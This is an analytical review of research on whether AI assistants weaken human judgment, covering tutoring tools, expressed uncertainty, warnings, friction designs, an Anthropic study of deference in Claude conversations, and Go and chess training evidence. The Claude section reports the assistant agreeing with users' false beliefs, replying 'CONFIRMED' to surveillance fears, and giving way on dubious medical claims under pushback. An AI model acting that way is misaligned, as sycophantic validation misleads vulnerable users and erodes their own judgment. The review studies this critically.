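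Inconvenience can also discourage students from using the tutor. Google and Fab AI note that often only about 5% of people voluntarily take up a new tool, so a study mode that students must turn on themselves may reach few of them. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI announced that it planned to train this behaviour directly into its main models once it had learned what works best. A student who wanted only the answer might then have to use a competitor's product.

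Students can switch assistants, which limits what any one developer can achieve, but this doesn't support premise 6. A student who leaves a tutoring assistant for one that just gives answers may well learn less, but that would be because the second assistant behaves differently, even if it is no more capable than the first.

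## Assistants that express doubt, ask first or slow the user down

The Turkish tutor protected students by refusing to give them answers, but someone who needs a contract clause explained by noon won't keep using an assistant that refuses. Designers have therefore proposed milder changes to assistants used at work. The assistant could say when it is unsure, give reasons and sources, ask for the user's view, slow the exchange down, or be less friendly.

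An assistant that expresses doubt, asks first or slows the user down might make people accept fewer wrong answers. But a change that makes people suspicious of everything will also make them reject right answers, and an assistant that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. Accepting fewer wrong answers also doesn't show that people judge better once the assistant is gone, which is what premise 4 is about.

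### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant that expresses doubt shows the user which answers to check. This can work only if she notices the doubt and the assistant expresses it mainly about weak answers.

People seem to notice how an assistant introduces an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable (2024)* measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
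|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. But people relied on "I would answer it's", which states no level of confidence, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". An assistant that leaves out its doubts may therefore sound fairly confident by default.

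These figures don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The earlier example shows why that matters. The assistant is right 95% of the time overall, but only 59% of the time on a doubtful tenth of its answers. In 1,000 answers it makes 50 mistakes, 41 of them among the 100 doubtful answers. Suppose people respond to its phrases as they did in the study.

| How it introduces its answers | Wrong answers relied on, of 50 | Right answers relied on, of 950 |
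|---|---|---|
| "I am certain" every time | 48 | 912 |
| "I'm not sure" for the 100 doubtful ones, "I am certain" for the rest | 10 | 858 |
| "I'm not sure" every time | 2 | 38 |

Well-placed doubt removes most of the harm, but the user loses 54 right answers, which she can still look up if she has time. An assistant that expresses doubt about everything is almost useless.

Real users may behave less predictably. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A GPT-4.1 chatbot showed them an answer to each question, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot.

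When people thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they were much less likely to agree with its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, and somewhat more likely to check websites. An assistant that expresses doubt when its answer is likely to be wrong might therefore prompt people to check that answer.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested statements of uncertainty on medical questions in 2024. According to Yazan and colleagues, people with the AI checked other sources less than people without it. Searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people who never had it.

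### A warning given once

A general warning is less precise than a statement of doubt, because it doesn't show which answers are weak. Vicente and Matute (2026) ran an unusually thorough test of such warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They counted people's mistakes when the AI gave wrong advice, when it gave right advice, and after it was gone.

Participants in their three experiments pretended to be doctors and classified 60 tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer each time. It was always wrong about one kind of sample, in which the majority was 60%, and right about the rest. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample the AI had got wrong. Its figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

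| | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told 20% of its advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told 80% of its advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warned that AI can err | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warned that AI can err | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
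| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning worked best in the second experiment, where the difference between the groups across both phases was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005). In the first experiment, the groups differed reliably only during the second half of their work with the AI. In the third, which repeated the second with more people, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on.

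Vicente and Matute still argue that the warning protected people afterwards in the third experiment. Compared with people who had never had the AI, unwarned people made more errors, while warned people weren't detectably different. But the warned and unwarned groups weren't detectably different from each other either, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

The warning did little harm when the AI was right, since people made about equally few mistakes whether or not they were warned. Most of those samples were easy enough to classify correctly without the AI's advice, but one kind was harder. In the third experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people without the AI misclassified 13% of these harder samples. People with the AI misclassified 5% if they had been warned and 3% if they hadn't.

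The last two columns of errors are also relevant to premise 4. After the AI was removed, people who had used it without a warning kept making its mistake, four times as often as people who had never seen it. They had apparently learned a bad rule from the AI, at least for a few minutes. They hadn't lost a skill through lack of practice, because they had classified every sample themselves.

It's unclear how the warning worked when it did. In the first experiment, participants who had heard nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its bad advice the most, even though they estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate. The warning may have changed how closely people checked the advice rather than how accurate they thought the AI was, although the "Verify" label in Skitka's flight simulator didn't make people check more closely.

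### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the user something to check. If the assistant says a clause is unenforceable because of a particular statute, the user can read the statute. But an explanation also makes an answer more persuasive, and people often take it as a sign of competence without checking it.

Evidence on whether explanations reduce over-reliance is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which explanations reduced it and others in which they increased it. They also note that the large review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked claims with either ChatGPT's explanations or Wikipedia passages. People given the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when the explanation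 was wrong. An average effect near zero can therefore occur when explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, because the benefit and the harm cancel out.

Some explanations require more thought from the user. A *partial* explanation leaves out some of the reasoning for the user to work out, and a *contrastive* one gives the assistant's reasons for choosing one option over a plausible alternative. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that, in earlier research, such designs reduced over-reliance and in some cases helped people learn over a longer period without making them less accurate in the meantime. Such learning would improve the user's own judgment, which ordinary explanations haven't clearly done.

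Yazan's chatbot always gave links with its answers, but they had little effect, even though sources should be easier to check than reasoning. The researchers made sure the links worked, yet those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. People who wanted to check ran their own searches instead, which is sensible if they distrust the chatbot's choice of sources.

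Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages also did not make people detectably more accurate, but consulting another AI did. The choice of questions partly explains this. The researchers deliberately gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from search results, so someone who checked it with a quick search could easily find the same mistake.

### Asking for the user's own view

If the office worker writes down her own answers first, she can see where she and the assistant disagree and check those answers. Researchers call a step that makes someone think before continuing a *cognitive forcing function*. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" have the same purpose.

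The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think*, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021). According to Ghosh and colleagues, people over-relied on the AI less with forcing functions, which are designed to make them think more carefully about its advice, than with ordinary explanations. But they tended to find the most effective forcing functions frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on longer work. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, which carried over into the draft. After giving a first impression, participants in one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked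 "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who were asked it over-relied less than those asked the what-if question (p = 0.008), but no group missed detectably fewer mistakes than the control group. The difference between the two questions may only mean that the what-if question distracted people. The groups also didn't differ detectably in how often they rejected good drafts.

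In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the researchers report that the question about assumptions roughly halved the odds of a correct judgment compared with the control group (p = 0.002). But this analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results. Tasks with planted mistakes were also harder than tasks without them in the raw results, but easier in this analysis. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had counted wrong judgments as right ones, in which case the question roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgment. If there was no such error, the question made correct judgments less likely.

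Participants in this experiment saw the AI's draft before the questions, so nobody formed their own answer first. They also never did a task without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether being made to think improved their own judgment.

### Friction in every exchange

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six chatbots, each awkward to use in a different way. Each of 24 participants wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power: one with each of these chatbots, one with an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, and one alone. Afterwards they rated how strongly they felt each paragraph was their own.

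| What the user had to deal with | Ownership, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.0 |
| Holding down four keys to see the reply | 3.0 |
| Drafting a reply before the chatbot gave its own | 3.0 |
| Seeing the reply for only 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
| Getting one sentence at a time | 3.4 |
| Writing at least 20 words and getting about half as many back | 3.9 |
| Getting only questions, never answers | 4.3 |
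| No chatbot | 4.7 |

All six kinds of friction increased workload. Writing a paragraph took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than six with the two slowest designs. On these tasks, every design with friction also took longer on average than writing without a chatbot.

People remembered more of what they had written with most of the awkward chatbots than with the ordinary one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 for paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 for those written with the one that only asked questions, and 0.88 for those written alone.

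Drafting a reply first was the only design that didn't detectably improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people gave their opinion and then let the chatbot turn it into finished prose, which they could adopt without much thought. This is a problem for methods that ask the user first, because effort at the start doesn't guarantee effort when the answer arrives. Chen and Gero also cite work by Zhi and colleagues in which people who began a task alone before getting help could reason better, but only when they had enough time.

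The essay topics had no correct answers, so the study couldn't measure whether friction made people accept fewer wrong ones or reject more right ones. Remembering one's own paragraph is a sign of involvement, but it doesn't show that a person could write a better one next time.

Participants also spent effort on things unrelated to the topic. One met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A participant who kept losing sight of the text reported coping with the "sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas. Friction is more likely to help when getting past it requires thinking about the question.

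### A less friendly assistant

Warmth could make people defer to an assistant without giving them any reason to, so removing it looks like an easy remedy. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave half the participants a chatbot that used emojis, began with "Amazing question!" and offered to continue the conversation. It restated the neutral chatbot's answers, so the two differed only in style.

The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but the odds of agreeing with a *right* answer were also about 1.9 times as high (p = 0.057). The two estimates are nearly identical, although only the first is statistically significant. Warmth most likely made people agree more in general, but this is uncertain because the result for all answers together could be chance (p = 0.077).

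Accuracy didn't detectably change. Half of this chatbot's answers were wrong, so people may have gained as much from agreeing with right answers as they lost from agreeing with wrong ones. If warmth has the same effect on agreement with an assistant that is right 95% of the time, users would be more accurate with a warm assistant than with a colder one. Someone who wants people to keep judging for themselves might still prefer the colder one, but couldn't argue that it makes them more accurate.

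The chatbots also differed only mildly in warmth. Participants rated the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 and the warm one 5.7. Because the chatbot answered before participants gave any opinion, the experiment couldn't test flattery in which an assistant endorses whatever the user already thinks. That kind would do more damage, since users would lose the disagreements that show them which answers to recheck.

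### When the assistant is rarely in doubt

As assistants improve, they have less reason to express doubt. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that people had marked as badly answered in an earlier collection, but found that newer models could answer most of them correctly, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves.

Suppose the assistant's accuracy rises from 95% to 99% and its doubts are as well placed as before. In 1,000 answers it now makes ten mistakes. It expresses doubt about 20 answers, including eight of the ten wrong ones. The office worker sees a warning once in 50 answers. The other 980 answers contain only two mistakes, so she has even less reason to question them.

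One reply is *selective friction*, which slows the user down only when the assistant is unsure. If each interruption takes three minutes, roughly what Chen and Gero's slowest designs added, the cost looks like this:

| | 95% assistant | 99% assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 1,000 answers | 50 | 10 |
| Doubtful answers | 100 | 20 |
| Mistakes among the doubtful answers | 41 | 8 |
| Minutes per mistake reached, if it interrupts every answer | 60 | 300 |
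| Minutes per mistake reached, if it interrupts only doubtful answers | 7 | 7 |

Premise 2 no longer holds for answers about which the assistant expresses doubt. Checking those answers is as worthwhile with the better assistant as with the worse one, provided the better assistant's doubts still correspond to its mistakes and the user can recognise a mistake.

But this helps mainly with over-reliance. The user would use her own judgment on only 20 answers in 1,000, too few to do much for her skill. To keep her in practice, the assistant would also have to interrupt her on ordinary answers, and those interruptions would seem pointless because ordinary answers are nearly always right.

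People may lose patience with checking well before accuracy reaches 99%. In *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, a focus-group participant imagined clinicians asking why, if AI gives "90% of the right answers", they should worry about the rest. This is one person's prediction about other people, but it matches the reasoning in premise 3.

### Users who prefer less friction

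Even a well-designed interruption is useless if people turn it off or choose a product without it, and there is some evidence that they would. Yazan and colleagues cite a comparison in which people were more satisfied with Bing's chatbot than with its search engine on all 24 tasks, although they performed no better with it. They also cite a study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. A company that makes its assistant plainer and slower could lose customers to one that doesn't, even if its users make better decisions.

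People don't always object to being slowed down. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had tried versions with and without forcing questions. Only one preferred no questions, and only two wanted everyday AI tools to leave them out. But they were paid for an hour of careful reviewing, and might feel differently when working through a lot of email.

Chen and Gero's participants mostly wanted to choose how the chatbot helped, and many described one that could switch between asking questions and helping directly. One found questions useful for studying but wanted them to be optional for writing. Questions frustrated another participant, who had already decided what to argue and only needed supporting information. Users who set their own limits can fit them to the task and are less likely to resent them. But they can also remove a limit when they most want a quick answer, which may be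 when they most need the limit.

A default would reach people who never open the settings. That could be most people, if Google and Fab AI are right that only about 5% voluntarily take up a new tool. But people might not keep a default that slows them down. In a pilot for their experiment, Yazan and colleagues gave participants a button that opened DuckDuckGo Lite, a search engine without AI summaries. Participants abandoned the button and used Google, so the researchers changed it to open Google instead. Participants may have missed the summaries or just preferred a familiar page, but either way they left the default for something they liked better that was one click away.

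Competition between assistants probably threatens well-placed expressions of doubt less than it threatens features that slow users down. Doubt that shows users which answers to check saves them time, so a rival that hides its doubts offers them little except a more confident tone. A timer or a compulsory question takes up their time whenever it appears, so it is more likely to last where a school or an employer chooses the assistant.

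## Deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude

People who use Claude at home can ask it whatever they like and leave if they don't like the reply, whereas pupils and employees may have to use an assistant that somebody else chose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant. To protect users' privacy, no person read them. One Claude model discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, such as requests for help with code, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,000.

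The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. For example, a woman might talk to Claude about a boyfriend who hasn't answered her messages for two days. If Claude tells her he is definitely seeing someone else, she may come to believe something false (*reality distortion*). If she asks Claude whether he is a bad partner and adopts its verdict, its values may replace her own (*value judgment distortion*). If Claude writes a breakup message and she sends it unchanged, she may do something that doesn't reflect what she wants (*action distortion*).

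The classifier also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
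| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

These are rates of *potential* distortion, meaning that the conversation could mislead someone. Sharma and colleagues don't consider deference harmful in itself, and they don't object to losing a skill that no longer matters, such as navigating by the stars when one has GPS. The rates therefore aren't a count of deference, but the higher ratings for value judgments and actions mostly describe people who repeatedly asked Claude to decide for them, which is close to deference on personal matters.

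To check the classifier, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy, because a classifier that rated everything "mild" would do so for every rating except "severe".

Errors matter most for the rarest ratings. The classifier rated about 1,140 conversations as having severe reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the 110,000 conversations it classified, about 1,100 of those ratings would be errors. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out that error rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

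### People who ask and an assistant that obliges

In conversations with moderate or severe value judgment distortion, nearly all users asked for Claude's verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few pushed back. This finding is partly circular, because the classifier was instructed to give a higher rating when a user regularly asked for such verdicts, and to treat pushback as a sign that the user was still thinking independently.

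Moderate or severe action distortion appeared in 13,172 conversations, but moderate or severe authority projection in only 539. So in at least 96% of the conversations where people handed over important personal decisions, they didn't regularly describe the AI's judgment as better than theirs. Some of the 539 were misclassified because users had told Claude to call *them* "Master". People evidently don't need to treat an assistant as a superior authority to let it write their messages, though they may believe it knows better without saying so.

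Claude usually gave people what they asked for. When people delegated actions, it most often wrote a complete script, sometimes including when to send the message. When they wanted moral judgments, it most often assessed somebody's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic".

Reality distortion was different, because its most common cause was Claude agreeing with something the user already believed. In some severe cases, people suspected that relatives or government agencies were watching them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Claude was deferring to the users, not the other way round, and an assistant that used its greater knowledge would have disagreed. The assistant's behaviour, rather than a gap in ability, can explain this kind of harm.

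But better behaviour didn't always help. One group of users repeatedly asked nearly the same question about their health or relationships. Claude often pointed out that they were seeking reassurance, and they often agreed but kept asking. In some conversations about dubious medical claims, Claude was cautious at first but gave way when users objected.

Anthropic describes the overall pattern as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliges instead of redirecting them. It concludes that reducing flattery is necessary but not sufficient, and that users also need to be educated. Anthropic has an interest in sharing the blame with its users, but the cases of people who kept asking for reassurance support its conclusion.

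### What users rewarded

To see whether people liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifier on more than 560,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% had a thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions.

Ratings were lower when users appeared to have acted against their own values because of Claude. But the classifier identified those cases partly by looking for regret, so low ratings are unsurprising. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

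These ratings matter because developers typically train a *preference model* to predict which of several answers people would prefer, then reward the assistant for answers that score well. If people prefer being told what to do, this training could produce the loop that Mitchell and colleagues feared, in which users' approval makes the assistant's conduct worse.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model favours replies that take over the user's judgment. They used 360 invented conversations designed to draw out such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the preference model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best. Letting it pick from more replies made little difference to how often its choice took over the user's judgment. Training on this preference model would therefore probably neither make the problem much worse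 nor fix it.

The test is also relevant to premise 6. The preference model sometimes chose a reply that took over the user's judgment when a better one was available, so a model could give either kind of reply without any change in its ability. But no real users saw these replies, so the test can't show whether the better ones would have led people to think for themselves. The classifier that graded the replies also sometimes treated near-identical ones differently.

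### More such conversations during 2025

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period. It rose sharply around June 2025, close to the release of two more capable models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. This fits the view that more capable assistants inevitably make people defer to them.

But the increase continued gradually over several months, whereas a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Sharma and colleagues leave open other explanations, such as changes in who used Claude or rated it, or users becoming more comfortable asking for personal advice. Growing comfort would resemble Harari's prediction that people will learn from experience to trust algorithms, although users may only have become used to confiding in Claude.

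The increase could also come from a change in which conversations people rate. As models make fewer mistakes, people have fewer failures to complain about, so personal conversations may make up more of what they rate. The share of thumbs up did rise from 76% to 84%, and the share of conversations about software fell. But distortion also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift between topics can't be the whole explanation.

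### Why relationships and not software?

The potential for at least moderate distortion was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. It was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of all conversations.

Capability alone doesn't easily explain this. If people deferred because the assistant was better, they should defer most about code, where Claude's advantage over an ordinary user is easy to demonstrate by running it. In a quarrel between partners, Claude has only one side's account, has never met either person, and can't look up the right answer.

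A defender of the capability explanation could fairly reply that the researchers were bound to get this result. They discarded purely technical conversations at the start and told the classifier not to count delegated technical work as distortion. A programmer who accepts a thousand lines of code without reading them would be rated "none", and so would a student who hands in an essay Claude wrote, unless the topic involved moral or personal values. Deference about code could be far more common than deference about relationships, and these figures wouldn't show it.

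The defender could also say that people *perceive* a large gap in capability in personal matters. Someone going through a breakup may think that almost anyone sees the situation more clearly than she does. This is plausible, but it stretches the idea of capability. If being calm or available late at night counts as being more capable, then almost any reason for asking an assistant counts as a capability gap.

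The first reply alone shows that the low rate for software isn't evidence against the capability explanation. But the high rate for relationships shows that some people let an assistant make decisions for them, even though nobody has shown that it makes those decisions better than they do.

### Harm, and harm compared with what?

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of users adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taking actions they regretted in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages Claude wrote, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people don't always come back to report bad outcomes and the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

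Even when someone regretted a message, she might have written a worse one without Claude or got equally bad advice from a friend, so the regret doesn't show that Claude left her worse off. The study looked only at Claude and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the pattern is due to Claude's behaviour and how much would occur with any chatbot.

Anthropic was also studying its own product. Two of the paper's four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation. The classifier was itself a Claude model, so it may miss some of the same things that Claude misses in conversation. Sharma and colleagues have published the classifier's instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own assistants.

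### What the developers' rules say

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. Claude should respond differently if the person has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

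This is a sensible standard, but Claude has to guess what the user would endorse, often from a single conversation. A thumbs up is a poor guide, since people sometimes approve of conversations they might later regret. The conversations in Sharma's study took place before Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, so they don't show whether it works.

OpenAI's equivalent, the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, aims to maximise users' autonomy, including their freedom to use and customise the tool as they wish. An earlier statement of its principles says that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". These aims can conflict. A user who just wants to be told whether to leave her husband is exercising her freedom by asking, but a direct answer may not help her reach her own decision.

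OpenAI also says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The clarification about premises could matter for people who want a false belief confirmed, if models follow it.

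Both companies admit that their models don't always follow these rules. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores cover everything from honesty to the quality of the work, so they are weak evidence about reliance.

OpenAI treats emotional dependence as a safety risk and trained GPT-5 to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. The Decoder reports that compliance on prompts about emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97% in testing.

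That large improvement suggests that training can change how a model responds to a dependent user. But the test scored only the model's replies, so it doesn't show whether anyone became less dependent. It also doesn't cover the office worker, who has no emotional attachment to her assistant and just stops reading the contracts. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds "significant gaps" in the public evidence that models follow their developers' rules. To test the rule in Claude's constitution, researchers would have to ask users weeks or months later whether they still endorsed the way they had relied on Claude.

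## Go and chess players since machines surpassed them

Under its constitution, Claude should consider whether people would endorse the way they rely on it. Go and chess programs have no such rule and simply show the best move they calculate to anyone who asks. They have been far better than any human for years. If a gap in ability were enough to weaken people's judgment, the judgment of Go and chess players should have weakened by now.

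In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and from 2017 players could download programs that were better than any professional. Shin Jin-seo, now ranked first in the world, said before a match in July 2026 that it is "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He won that match against KataGo, the strongest program, but only with a two-stone head start. The head start was worth 18.5 points, or an estimated 99% chance of winning, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), and he still lost the first game.

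### Seventy years of professional moves

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how well professional Go players played from 1950 to 2021. They took the first 60 moves of each game, more than 5.8 million moves in all, and had the Go program KataGo find the best move in each position. They compared the chance of winning after KataGo's move with the chance after the player's. If KataGo's move gave 52% and the player's gave 49%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

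The quality of moves hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. The rise was about 0.6 points per move after adjusting for differences between players, so it doesn't just reflect a stronger generation replacing a weaker one. The study had no comparison group of professionals without AI, and Shin and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused the improvement, but it is hard to think of anything else in 2016 and 2017 that would explain it.

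TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data show only a minimal effect on human performance. But an improvement of 0.6 points per move adds up to about 18 points, because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. By KataGo's estimate, a player at the new standard would go from an even game to roughly a 68% chance of winning by move 60 against a player at the old standard. The lead would be less secure in practice, because people don't play the rest of the game as well as KataGo. The study doesn't show whether play after move 60 improved too, and Shin Jin-seo's three games against KataGo lasted between 221 and 290 moves.

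The title's claim about novelty has weaker support. Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that made the sequence different from every earlier game in their database. After 2016 this move came sooner, and its quality improved by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 for other moves. But before 2016 these new moves were about 0.6 points worse than the others, so they only caught up. Since only one move per game counts as new, those moves directly account for about 3% of the overall improvement. Leaving familiar sequences earlier may also have led to better moves afterwards, but the study doesn't establish that.

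The gap between elite Go players and the best programs has kept widening since 2016, according to The Korea Times, and some analysts think an even match might require a six-stone head start. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the July match, said that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult. Under Premise 5, the gap should widen, and it did, but human skill was rising at the same time.

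### Copied moves or better judgment?

Since KataGo rated the moves, a player who had memorised its choices would have scored very well without understanding them. Shin and colleagues therefore removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and found a similar improvement in the rest. This test doesn't rule out copying, because players may have memorised KataGo's second choice or another program's first choice.

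Moves from later in the game are better evidence, because there are far too many possible positions for players to memorise an answer to each. By move 21, 99% of games had departed from every earlier game in the database, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too. Players' replies also improved when an opponent had just strayed from KataGo's best line, although players may have studied the most common of these mistakes at home.

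Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now copy AI moves rather than develop their own style, and that Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's choices more than 37% of the time. That figure means little without a comparison, and in Shin and colleagues' data, which go back to 1950, about 40% of professionals' moves matched KataGo's, although the two figures may cover different parts of the game.

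*프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, a report in the South Korean newspaper 세계일보, describes how professionals now study by starting from the "blue spot", which marks the program's best move, and trying to work out the reason for it. They still can't explain many of these moves. An official at the Korea Baduk Association, which runs professional Go in the country, says players often follow the program's sequence until they can no longer keep up, and that fights in the centre of the board tend to break out at that point. This suggests professionals memorise part of the opening and then have to rely on their own judgment, which also seems to have improved.

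### Chess computers as training partners

Chess programs surpassed the best humans before Go programs did, and one beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The most useful evidence on learning comes from before then, when chess computers were still weaker than the champions. They went on sale in Western countries from 1977 but stayed practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until the late 1980s. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI Competing Against Humans*, used this difference to estimate how the computers affected players' results. Their data covered more than 20,000 players and half a million tournament games, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*.

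The computers helped players improve by taking the place of human training partners, who were scarce. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports a gain of roughly 11 points a year on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. An 11-point lead gives a player an expected score of about 51.6% against an otherwise equal opponent. Five years of such gains would raise that to about 58%.

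Weaker players gained most from training with computers, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat. A computer had to be better than the player to help much, so people learned partly because of the gap in ability. But players who trained this way didn't learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them.

These computers served mainly as opponents, so players still had to find every move themselves. Modern programs can also recommend moves.

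### A button that shows the best move

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested how that option affects learning. They recruited 216 chess club members with at least a year of training for 12 weeks of practice at home. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that about half were 18 or younger, and that participants could earn bonuses of up to $150.

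Everyone played against a program set to their own level. In critical positions, the platform signaled to them that there was an optimal move but did not show it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the move or showed and explained it. A randomly chosen group also had a button that showed the best move at any time. According to the project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, this button was the only difference between the groups.

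Students without the button improved by 64%, and students with it by 30%, Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The difference remained in tests weeks after the training, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*. The button helped students play better during practice at first, but by the end, those who had never had it were playing practice games just as well.

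Students with the button also played 24% fewer practice games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, that alone would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%, explaining a little less than half the difference. The rest would have to come from learning less in each game. Poulidis and colleagues found that asking for help did harm only in positions that were difficult but within the student's reach. That finding is less certain than the main one, because students chose when to ask.

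This chess experiment is stronger evidence against premise 6 than the Turkish mathematics experiment, because the chess program was equally capable in both groups, whereas the Turkish tutor also had more accurate answers than the plain chatbot. Withholding one feature of the chess program roughly doubled the gain. The chess experiment compared only two arrangements, and did not test Knowledge at Wharton's other suggestions of making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests.

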